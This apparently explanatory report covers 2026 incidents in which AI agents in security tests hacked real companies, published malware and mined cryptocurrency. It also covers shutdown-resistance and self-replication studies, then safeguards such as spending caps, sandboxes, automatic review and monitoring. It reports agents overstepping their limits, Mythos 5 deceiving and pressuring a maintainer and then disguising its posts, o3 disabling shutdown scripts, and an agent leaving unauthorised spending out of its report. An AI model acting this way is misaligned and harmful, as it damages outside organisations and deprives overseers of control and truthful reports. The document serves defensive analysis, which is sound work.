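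People noticed parts of this early but did not stop it. One OpenAI team saw the message board and forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27, a security alert led responders to the ExploitGym runs, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had been attacked. OpenAI's own alarm came on July 19, nearly eight weeks after the first sighting, and the company connected it to the Hugging Face attack the next day.

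OpenAI already had software that monitors models' written reasoning for misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. After the incident, the company locked away the main model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), paused some training, built more isolated sandboxes and required this monitoring for its more capable models in training and tests that use tools.

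The agents were working without the safeguards that customers' agents have. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software reduced the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. That is OpenAI's own figure, and the independent investigators did not examine its safeguards. The main source of the activity was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of it.

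Some agents read the board and refused to take part. Others objected but then gave way. One of these paused over an attack on a real company until another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation although the sender had no more authority than it did. Always-on agents that exchange messages could make the same mistake.

The day before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, it reported that it had paused a different unreleased model after the model left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

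### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which had led to unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Here too, the agents had to break into a fictional company's network and find a flag. They were told that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had left the internet connection open.

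In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web domain matched the fictional target's name. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real but carried on.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to go further. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real. It then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

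The third model, an unreleased research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic sees a possible improvement from older models to newer ones but warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases.

The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found them on July 24, so at least one went unnoticed for about three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on outside testers. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also mentions a temporary halt in training.

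Anthropic considers these incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the model's values. That is fair for the start of each run, because the model had received false information about where it was. It is less convincing for the four Opus 4.7 runs, which continued after the evidence had changed.

### Meta, the UK institute and Kimi K3

TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports two more disclosures on August 5. One came from Meta. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model broke into another company during a hacking test and changed that company's internal systems. A Meta spokesperson, quoted by Willison (2026), blamed a configuration error by Irregular that had left internet access open. According to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity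 testing*, Irregular told Reuters that this was the same fault Anthropic had disclosed and that the model had not escaped from a sandbox.

The other came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

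In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and created several false identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

This went on from July 25 to 28, when a general security alarm picked up unusual traffic. AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. It has since begun building tighter network controls and live monitoring. Some instructions wrongly made the task look impossible to complete legitimately, which may have encouraged the agents to break the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed.

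In AISI's test, nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) involved unsanctioned actions, compared with one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%). In Anthropic's review, the rate across its models was about one in 23,500. The figures are not directly comparable because the two organisations set different tasks and counted different things, so no single number can describe how often agents leave their assigned work. An ordinary office agent has no instruction to hack anything, so its rate should be much lower than the rates in AISI's test. But it does have open internet access, as AISI's agents did, so the test is closer to everyday use than a sealed sandbox is.

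In a milder case, the security firm Frontier Security gave a hacking task to Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reports that the model went online and copied the answers from GitHub, though it hacked no one. *Kimi K3 Escaped Its Sandbox and Cheated the Benchmark* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Frontier Security blamed the model's lack of guardrails, while AISI blamed the tester's configuration.

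AISI has the better explanation of how the model got out, since a properly closed sandbox would have contained it. But configuration mistakes are common, and AISI has shown in separate tests that leading models can reliably exploit several well-known ones.

### Taking computing power and money

Unlike the agents in those tests, ROME, an experimental agent from teams linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, did not have a task that involved breaking into something. It was learning to write code when it began using its trainers' processors to mine cryptocurrency. This makes it the clearest reported case of an agent taking resources that nobody had asked it to get.

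ROME learned by trial and error, running commands in sandboxes and receiving rewards for successful results. According to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*, the agent diverted processors from its own training and opened a hidden connection to an outside server. The researchers first thought the activity was an ordinary break-in. Cointelegraph quotes the team as writing that the violations "recurred intermittently" over several runs, with no clear pattern in their timing.

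heise's *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training* reports that the team noticed the mining only because a firewall raised alarms. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduced ROME, describes sandbox software that can report each sandbox's resource use, but being able to measure this evidently did not ensure that an alarm would go off.

The reason ROME did this is less certain. Its developers called the behaviour an "instrumental" side effect of training, meaning a step towards some other goal. Crypto News Australia's *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training* goes further, saying that the training process had identified extra computing power and money as useful. But mining would not help an agent finish a coding task, and it took processors away from the training. ROME may have happened to run commands it had seen in its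 training text. The headline of Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) implies more planning than the evidence supports.

An agent that mines cryptocurrency on its developers' machines is also far from supporting itself. It would have to receive the coins, keep control of them and spend them on a computer that its developers could not switch off.

Mythos 5 came closer to seeking money for a purpose. It needed an email account to publish its software package, and the account required a phone number. It tried several ways to get money for a number, but all of them failed. It then found a free email provider that did not require one. Agents may not need money if they can find free services or stolen accounts, and OpenAI's agents used the application they had taken over on Modal as a base for later attacks.

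### Copying themselves

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes laboratory tests in which agents broke into a vulnerable server, installed a working model there and had the new copy attack the next target. Within a year, the success rate rose from 6% with Claude Opus 4 to 81% with Opus 4.6, and from zero with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. After a single prompt, the smaller open model Qwen3.6-27B spread across four machines on three continents, using a different flaw each time.

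The percentages are best read as a measure of skill, because the researchers had set up the machines to be vulnerable and had asked for the copying. Anthropic and OpenAI also keep the weights of their commercial models on their own servers, so a customer's agent running on Opus does not have the weights to copy.

A model's size is another obstacle to copying it. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit connection can transfer in about seven minutes. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2,000 gigabytes and needs about four and a half hours. Running it also requires a cluster of expensive processors, which few hacked servers have. The easiest models to copy are therefore usually less capable.

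An always-on agent can also be copied without its model. An OpenClaw agent consists largely of software, text files and a key to a model provider, which all fit on a cheap server. This is much easier than copying the model too, but the copy is also easier to stop, because it stops working when the provider cancels the key.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, includes a test of whether agents copy themselves without being asked when repeatedly threatened with termination. It treats such copying as a sign of "survival-driven" behaviour. The report as a whole covers 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

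However, the agent had instructions to keep its service available, so termination would have made it fail at its job. Copying itself to another machine was an obvious way to keep the service running, and a human administrator with the same instructions might also set up a spare server. Repeating the test without the availability instruction, or with a clear statement that the termination was authorised, would show whether the agent was trying to survive or following its instructions.

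### Resisting being stopped

The best-known experiments on shutdown are ambiguous in the same way. Salib (2025) reports in *Rogue AI Moves Three Steps Closer* that by the end of 2024, tests had shown models lying, disabling oversight and trying to copy themselves to avoid changes, although they were not yet capable enough to succeed.

In 2025, the nonprofit Palisade Research gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next one. OpenAI's o3 and several other models sometimes disabled the shutdown script and continued working.

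Researchers at Google DeepMind objected that the models had been told both to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown, but not which instruction came first. When the researchers stated that shutdown took priority, o3 stopped interfering. Palisade then tested clearer wording itself. Some models interfered less often, but others still disabled the shutdown script in some runs after being explicitly told not to.

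Ambiguity therefore explains much of the original result, but not all of it. The remaining cases do not show that a model wants to survive, because trying to finish the task would also explain them. The motive matters less to an owner whose agent has disabled its off switch. Always-on agents often have standing goals that a shutdown would interrupt.

The 2026 incidents suggest that agents can get around restrictions even when they aren't trying to avoid being switched off. After OpenAI cleared the message board, removed exposed credentials and blocked a known route, its agents found new ways within days to communicate and get online. AISI's agent considered continuing under a new identity when it met resistance. In both cases, the agents were still working on the tasks their testers had set.

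For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a rogue deployment as a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but did not have the means to make these deployments highly robust against efforts to find and remove them.

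The motive was mostly a willingness to cheat. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* quotes METR's finding that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, and suggests that an agent might take extra computing power for the same reason. Each company could withdraw from the exercise without explanation and remove confidential details, so METR's report may have missed unfavourable evidence. It also predates the Hugging Face attack by four months, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to remove in the months after the report.

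An agent is harder to remove if it runs on an open-weight model, because no provider can cut off access to the model. In a US government test described by NIST (2026), the open-weight model Kimi K3 took over a small simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven of ten. The network had no active defenders, and the testers had given the model initial access and told it to attack, so the result is weak evidence that K3 could survive on real machines whose owners were looking for it. If a copy did establish itself, K3's developer, Moonshot, could not switch it off, and somebody would have to find each machine it was running on.

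## Limiting what an agent can reach, spend and destroy

A safeguard can change how the model behaves or restrict what the agent can do. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, to ask before making a purchase and to refuse bank transfers (*Introducing ChatGPT agent*, 2025). Such training makes an unwanted payment less likely but can't block one. If the model attempts a payment anyway, a bank login without permission to transfer money will block it.

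Software-enforced limits can reduce how fast an agent does damage, how long it has to do so, or how much it can reach. They also block some useful work, and none protects against every kind of failure.

### Turns, time, retries and money

The simplest limit is a cap on how many times an agent can call the model. The basic agent in stevehanov.ca's *Building Autonomous AI Agents* stops when it reaches its cap and returns the message "max iterations exceeded". A cap like this would stop the endless web search in Bisheng. But it counts only model calls, and one reply can request several tools. An agent limited to 50 model calls can make 1,000 searches if each reply requests 20, so paid tools need their own limit.

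A time limit also stops an agent that is stuck waiting for a slow tool and using hardly any turns. The limit has to stop everything the run started, or background scripts like the ones Ash left behind will keep running.

Software can limit retries by doubling the wait after each failure. If the first wait is one second, only 11 retries fit into an hour. The financial company's agent made more than 15,000 calls in an hour, at about $3.30 each. If they were all retries of one failed repair, doubling the wait would have cut the bill from about $50,000 to about $40. The drawback is slower recovery. After 11 retries, the agent may wait another half hour after the fault has cleared.

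According to Anthropic, developers who build on Claude Code's agent loop can set cost limits in their own software. A cost limit works best when the software reserves the most a call could cost before making it. If the software checks only that some money remains, an agent with 50 helpers working at once could start 50 $2 calls with one cent left in the budget and overspend by almost $100.

None of these bounds stops an agent from starting too many runs. Particle News' *OpenAI rolls out scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* reports that each scheduled task can run at most once an hour and that users can have five to 15 active tasks, depending on their subscription. At those limits, 15 tasks could start at most 360 runs a day. OpenAI may also pause tasks that nobody attends to, which would stop a forgotten heartbeat but could also stop a monitor that its owner expected to stay quiet.

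A hard stop can cause harm if it comes halfway through a job. An agent might pay an invoice on its last permitted turn and never record the payment, so the next run would pay it again. To prevent this, the software can attach the invoice number to the payment and have the payment service refuse a second payment with the same number.

### Sandboxes

*Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex runs commands on macOS, Linux and Windows within file and network limits that the user controls. According to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), Codex can by default read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run commands within that boundary. It needs the user's authorisation for anything else, including many ordinary network requests.

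These defaults would have stopped the agent that edited a separate project's files. At PocketOS, the agent might still have read the stray access key, but its deletion request to Railway would have waited for someone to approve it.

A sandbox protects less when the agent's job requires a connection that can also be used to do damage. If an agent has permission to contact Railway to change a web domain, a limit that checks only the network address will also let it send a deletion request. Akamai's *From Clawdbot to OpenClaw* recommends replacing a general command line with specific, pre-approved commands. An agent could then have a command for changing a domain but none for deleting a volume. However, somebody has to write and maintain a command for each kind of work, and the agent cannot improvise when it meets a new kind.

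Owners can also expand what a sandbox lets an agent reach. A dot normally works on its own cloud computer, but Riley reports that with permission it can work directly on the owner's laptop. It can then reach the laptop's files, and a mistake there is much harder to contain. The break-ins during hacking tests showed that a misconfigured sandbox may contain very little.

### Keys that expire and accounts of the agent's own

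Narrower permissions or an expiry date could have made the PocketOS key harmless. A key that expired after 15 minutes would have been useless to an agent that found it months later in a forgotten file.

The drawback of short-lived keys is that an agent may look for another way in when one expires. Renewal therefore has to be automatic, and an agent that wakes every half hour and needs a new key each time will use 48 a day.

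A separate service can hold the keys instead. To save an invoice as a draft, for example, the agent sends a request to the service, which checks the request, adds the key and forwards both to the accounting software. The agent never has a key that it could leak or use for something else. However, the service becomes a valuable target for attackers, and if it fails, all the agents that depend on it stop working.

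OpenAI's 2025 agent kept passwords from the model by having the user type them into the agent's browser. That requires a person at the keyboard, so it does not suit an agent that works at night. Ortiz says Dots can now sign in to websites through a password manager.

An agent also needs its own account. If it uses an employee's login, it can open everything the employee can, and if it deletes a file, the records show that the employee did it. OpenAI describes an employee's personal dot as "an extension of you". Reynar (2026) reports in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* that OpenAI is also testing specialist dots, which a company sets up for one job with their own identity and credentials. A company could withdraw such a dot's access without locking anyone else out. The account takes work to set up, and its permissions tend to grow if nobody reviews them.

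Services can also use an agent's identity to protect themselves. ChatGPT agent signs every web request, according to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, so a website can recognise its requests and limit their rate separately. Such a limit would have protected DN42's small servers from a 20-gigabit scan. But it also slows legitimate work, and it cannot prevent a single deletion, which stays within any rate limit. An owner who runs an agent on rented servers may not sign its requests.

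### Two designs for containing an agent

*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) argues that agents like OpenClaw are insecure by default because they combine untrusted text, autonomous action, add-on software and privileged access to the machine in one cycle. Removing any one of these would make the product less useful, so the alternative is to divide them between parts of the system with different permissions.

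OpenAI runs persistent agents like OpenClaw with trusted control-plane services, the Codex sandbox, automatic review, agent identity and observability. A control plane is the software that starts agents and manages their settings and permissions, and observability means keeping logs and measurements of what a system is doing. This arrangement matters most for an agent that can edit its own instruction files, because rewriting them doesn't change what the agent can do if its permissions are stored in a trusted service outside the sandbox.

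Logs also need to be kept separate from the agent. *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, October 2026) reported that one of OpenAI's research agents had spent test cryptocurrency without permission and left the spending out of its report. An owner who relied on the agent's report would not have known about the spending, but a payment record kept by the wallet would show it. Fortunately, the wallet held test money, which is also a simple way to limit losses.

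Anthropic's guide for developers also puts permissions in the software around the agent cycle, along with the inbox, timers, memory and outbox. Most of those parts keep the agent working from one run to the next, while nearly everything in OpenAI's list restricts or monitors it. The two probably differ because they were written for different readers. A small studio can get most of the protection it needs from an accounting login that can only save drafts, but a company with hundreds of agents can't check their logins by hand and needs a central service to do it.

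### Reading in the background and asking before acting

Dots combine these approaches by giving the agent different permissions depending on how the work began. When a dot looks for ways to help without a task from its owner, it can only read from the owner's connected apps. In an example from OpenAI, a dot finds that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper and checks the shop's price-match policy, but starts the refund request only after the owner approves. Purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet also require the user's approval.

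A dot can do more when its owner has assigned it a task, whether or not anyone is watching. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that owners define what dots can do on their own, and that a separate check comes before they act. A dot with a standing task can therefore act at three in the morning, within the owner's settings.

ChatGPT tasks that start when an email or Slack message arrives keep the connected app's existing permissions and pause if an action needs approval, according to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*. A stranger's email can start such a task but does not give it new permissions.

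Limiting an agent to read-only work prevents it from deleting data, making payments or sending unwanted messages. It also causes delays, because the owner has to approve each action, such as a refund that must be accepted before the offer ends. Reading still costs money, and the cost can be high for an agent with a long history.

Read-only access to an app does not necessarily prevent leaks. If an agent can read confidential mail and open web pages, it can include text from the mail in the address of a page it requests. Preventing this requires limiting the agent's network access as well as its access to the app.

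### Deletions the owner can undo

A delay before deletion takes effect gives the owner time to notice a mistake. Railway's 48-hour delay can run out over a weekend, while a seven-day delay would cover even a long one. The agent must not have permission to end the delay early, because it could then delete a file and immediately make the deletion permanent. Longer delays use more storage and keep personal data around longer after a customer has asked a company to erase it.

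Backups protect against deletions that take effect immediately. OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* added full backups in October 2026. A backup helps only if the agent can't delete it, so a copy on the same machine is of little use when the agent has full access to the files. It is safer for a separate account to collect the copies, using credentials the agent has never had.

Backups work less well against slow damage. If an agent miscopies figures for three weeks and the company keeps two weeks of backups, every backup contains some of the errors. Backups and delays also cannot recall an email or reliably recover a payment once it has gone out.

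### An invoice agent's worst night

Suppose the design studio described earlier now lets its agent pay small bills. The studio has $60,000 in the bank, and nobody checks on the agent between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. The second column below shows the permissions the agent might have without limits, and the third shows those it might have with limits.

| Resource | Without limits | With limits |
|---|---|---|
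| Email | Reads and sends from the whole mailbox | Reads the invoice folder, writes only to the owner |
| Accounting records | Adds, edits and deletes | Adds drafts only |
| Payments | Any amount to anyone | Known suppliers, up to $500 each, $1,500 a night and $6,000 a month |
| Model calls | Up to 2 million tokens a minute | Up to $20 a night |
| Cloud servers | A key that can rent up to $100 an hour | No key |
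| Backups | Can delete them | No access |

The worst possible loss is the sum of what the agent could lose through each resource. An agent that uses 2 million tokens a minute at $5 per million spends $10 a minute, or $6,000 over ten hours. If it also deletes the records and their backups, and a bookkeeper needs 20 days at $400 a day to rebuild them, that adds $8,000. With limits, the worst it can do to the records is produce a night's worth of wrong drafts, which take half a day to clear up.

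| Possible loss in one night | Without limits | With limits |
|---|---:|---:|
| Payments | $60,000 | $1,500 |
| Model calls | $6,000 | $20 |
| Cloud servers | $1,000 | $0 |
| Repairing the records | $8,000 | $200 |
| **Total** | **$75,000** | **$1,720** |

The limits cut the worst-case loss by about 98%. Of the $1,720 that remains, $1,500 would be payments to suppliers the studio knows, who would probably return an overpayment. The totals don't include business lost while the studio's books are unusable or harm from leaked client data.

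These limits work only if something outside the agent enforces them. The bank or payment service has to check each payment against the supplier list and keep the running total, and the agent must not be able to edit the list or the total.

The limits also have to fit the work. Imagine the studio receives 40 invoices a month, of which 32 are below $500, come from known suppliers and average $180. Those 32 total $5,760, just under the monthly cap, so the agent can pay them and leave the other eight for the owner. With a cap of $100 per payment, the owner would have to approve most of the invoices, and the agent would save little time.

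### How permitted actions add up

A limit on each payment does not restrict how many payments the agent makes. With only the $500 limit, an agent paying one $500 bill a minute could empty the $60,000 account in two hours. The nightly cap prevents that, but it would still allow $45,000 in payments over 30 nights if nobody noticed. The monthly cap reduces this to $6,000.

Agents can also exceed a spending cap when several runs share it. Suppose an agent has spent $1,100 of its $1,500 cap when two runs start together. If both check the total before either pays, each can pay a $400 bill, bringing the total to $1,900. To prevent this, the payment service has to reserve the money for one run before it responds to the other. Ten agents with separate nightly caps of $1,500 can also spend $15,000 a night from one account, unless the bank limits the account as a whole.

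Some actions are harmful in combination even though there is no total to limit. Reading a client list and opening a supplier's website are both normal office work, but an agent that does both can leak the list. One remedy is to switch off the agent's web access for the rest of a run once it has read confidential material. But then it can't look up a supplier's new address in that run, and material saved in its notes could still leak in a later run that has web access.

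An attacker can deliberately stay within the limits. Someone who takes over a known supplier's email account could send a believable bill for $490 every week. eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw and the Growing Security Risks of Agentic AI* warns that compromised agents often act within their authorised permissions, which makes an attack hard to distinguish from normal work. The studio's caps would keep the weekly loss small but wouldn't reveal the fraud. A person or another program still has to compare the bills with what the studio ordered.

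### Whether owners will keep the limits on

A common objection to tight limits is that they make agents useless, so people switch the limits off. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex's default limits frustrate users and often make long background sessions impossible, so some users switch to Full Access mode, in which the environment enforces no rules. Tightening a limit can therefore leave people less protected.

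In an illustrative snapshot from OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 agent actions took place inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720, or 7.2%, would have interrupted the user in manual mode. At that rate, an always-on agent taking 200 steps a day would ask for approval about 14 times a day. A single request at night could leave it idle until morning because nobody would answer.

The strictest spending limit may not be the safest in practice, because some owners may find it so annoying that they remove every restriction. Suppose a quarter of the invoice agent's owners did this under the $1,500 nightly limit. The worst-case loss would then average about $20,000 across all owners. If only 2% did so under a looser limit of $5,000 a night, the average would be about $6,600, even though each owner who kept the limit could lose more. These percentages are invented for illustration.

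The objection applies most to limits that make an agent stop and ask for approval, and much less to spending caps, separate backups and expiring keys, which a well-configured agent seldom runs into. Owners can also allow routine actions in advance. Codex accepts such exceptions in its configuration and rules files, so a user who keeps approving the same harmless network request can allow just that request. OpenAI's other response is automatic review, which left only three of the 720 actions for the user.

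Weak limits also keep organisations from using agents. *OpenClaw Enterprise* (Lin, 2026) states that IT departments in most organisations ban platforms like OpenClaw by default, and that organisations want stronger shared standards for security, safety and governance before they adopt agents fully. The product of the same name, still in development, is meant to give these organisations a control plane without making the agents less capable. Lin is promoting a product, but a company that now bans agents could still do more with a tightly limited one than with none.

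## Reviewing and stopping an agent when no person is watching

Requiring an agent to ask before acting works only if somebody reads each request and answers it. At night nobody answers, so the work stops, and during the day people start approving requests without reading them once they have seen enough of them. An owner can avoid both problems by turning the requests off, but then nobody checks the agent's riskier actions.

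AI companies rely mainly on automatic review, in which a second model approves or refuses actions that a person would otherwise decide on. This lets the agent keep working unattended, but it misses some dangerous actions, so the owner also needs a way to notice problems and stop the agent.

### Approval fatigue

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are for safe commands. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do push back when something seems worth reading.

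Anthropic tested this more directly with 1,053 paid testers, who thought they were taking part in an ordinary coding study. At some point in each session, Anthropic switched the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic review blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

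Having a person check as well would have added very little. Of the 116 commands that automatic review let through, the testers caught six.

The testers had no code or data of their own at stake, so they probably took less care than a real owner would. Anthropic also published the study to explain why it was making automatic review the default. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, since the testers had equally little to lose at the start.

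Fatigue also leads people to remove the checks. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of users had pre-approved every command beginning with "python". This lets an agent do almost anything without further approval, including deleting files or sending them to a stranger.

Gomes and McPeak write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor added automatic review because people stop reading carefully after enough prompts. Asking less often may therefore make each answer more useful. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a prototype at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person on Slack. If an agent made 14 requests a day, a person would receive one or two of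 them, and any sent at 3 a.m. would still wait until morning.

### How automatic review works

OpenAI added automatic review to Codex in April 2026. The agent still works inside its sandbox, and the reviewer becomes involved only when the agent asks to do something outside it:

1. The agent submits the action it wants to take.
2. A separate agent, which ran on GPT-5.4 at launch, considers what the user asked for, the security policy and the damage the action could do.
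3. If the reviewer approves, the action runs.
4. If it refuses, the working agent receives the reason and can look for a safer route. Repeated refusals end the run.

Trębacz and colleagues use a separate reviewer that has no task to finish, because an agent trained to finish tasks may treat an approval request as one more obstacle.

In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewer approved 713 of the 720 that went outside the sandbox and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

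The snapshot is good evidence that automatic review interrupts people much less, but it doesn't show that the reviewer caught anything dangerous. In a sample of requests that users had approved, the reviewer refused 0.9%. At that rate, it would refuse six or seven of 720 requests even if all were harmless.

The reviewer also doesn't check actions inside the sandbox, so an agent that is allowed to edit a folder can wreck the files there without asking. OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, adds that the feature applies only when the agent is set to ask for approval, so the reviewer checks nothing when approvals are set to "never".

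Anthropic's equivalent, auto mode, gives the reviewer less to read. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages it has read. The agent's explanations therefore can't sway the reviewer, and text on a hostile web page can't reach it directly. The drawback is that the reviewer sometimes can't determine where a detail came from, such as whether the agent looked up or guessed the number of a job it is asking to cancel.

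Auto mode first applies a quick filter, which wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions. The model then reasons at more length about only the flagged actions, which cuts the share of harmless actions it blocks to 0.4%.

After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode hands the decision to the user. If the run has no user interface, it ends the process instead. Anthropic also documents that, in non-interactive runs where the developer has set no permission mode, the software denies any call that needs approval unless the developer allowed it in advance. This is a sensible default for unattended work, though it may leave a job unfinished for the owner to fix later.

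### What the reviewer misses

The published miss rates vary enormously with the kind of action and how clearly the user had permitted or ruled it out.

| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI: invented cases of an agent overstepping its task | 9.7% | |
| OpenAI: invented prompt-injection attacks | 0.7% | |
| OpenAI: real requests that users had approved | | 0.9% |
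| Anthropic: 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its task | 17% | |
| Anthropic: 1,000 invented data leaks | 5.7% | |
| Anthropic: 10,000 real actions by its staff's agents | | 0.4% |

Anthropic's 17% is the most informative of the miss rates because the actions came from real sessions, but it is based on only nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the reviewer treated the request as consent to overwrite the project's history.

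This weakness is serious in an always-on agent because its instructions may be months old and very general. "Keep the mailbox tidy" could seem to permit a mass deletion. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test in which auto mode missed 81% of risky actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Ordinary work contains far fewer hard cases, so the 81% figure can't be used to estimate the everyday rate. The result does suggest that an owner can improve the reviewer's decisions by writing clearer instructions.

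OpenAI's 0.7% figure for prompt injection looks optimistic compared with an outside evaluation commissioned by Anthropic. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against coding agents. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19% of the attacks succeeded with full access and 5.8% with automatic review. The review therefore stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

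None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks bypassed, so most of the resistance comes from the models themselves. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published these results, and its attack success rate may now be lower.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety software had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. The comparison is weak because users chose the mode themselves. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, and users who follow that advice put their most dangerous work in the manual group.

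A reviewer that misses one dangerous action in ten can still be very useful. Suppose an agent makes 14 requests a day, or about 5,100 a year, and five of those are dangerous. The reviewer would let one through every two years on average, rather than all five each year. However, at OpenAI's 0.9% rate of mistaken refusals, it would also refuse about 46 harmless requests a year, or about ten for every dangerous one it stopped. An owner who sees that many mistaken refusals may start overruling them without reading, which is a form of approval fatigue. An organisation with 100 such agents should still expect about 50 dangerous actions a year to get past the reviewer.

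Anthropic gives examples of what its reviewer has caught internally. One agent, asked to set up read-only access to billing, tried to use a role with full administrative control. Another tried to kill processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. A person might have caught either one, but probably not after reviewing dozens of other requests that afternoon.

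Neither company treats its reviewer as foolproof. In OpenAI's attack tests, people and automated tools misled the reviewer into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its purpose could submit a request that looks harmless. In October 2026, OpenAI revised the check after two internal tasks disrupted monitoring, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026).

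### Monitoring and alerts

Automatic review checks an action before the agent takes it. Monitoring checks a whole run, or many runs, for signs of trouble such as rising costs, repeated failures or messages to people the agent has never contacted. It can detect damage that builds up slowly through steps that each looked acceptable.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said it was broadly deploying monitoring for misaligned behaviour. It also uses such monitoring to compare models. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

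A monitor should run somewhere the agent can't change. EconoTimes reports that monitoring for Codex runs in the service that handles requests to the model, outside the agent's direct control. A small business can get some of the same protection by having its bank text the owner about every payment.

False alarms become a problem at scale. If an organisation has 100 agents and each runs every half hour, that makes 4,800 runs a day. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of them raises 48 false alarms a day, and whoever is on call will learn to ignore them. It makes more sense to wake a person only for the few alarms that could involve serious damage and to put the rest in a daily summary.

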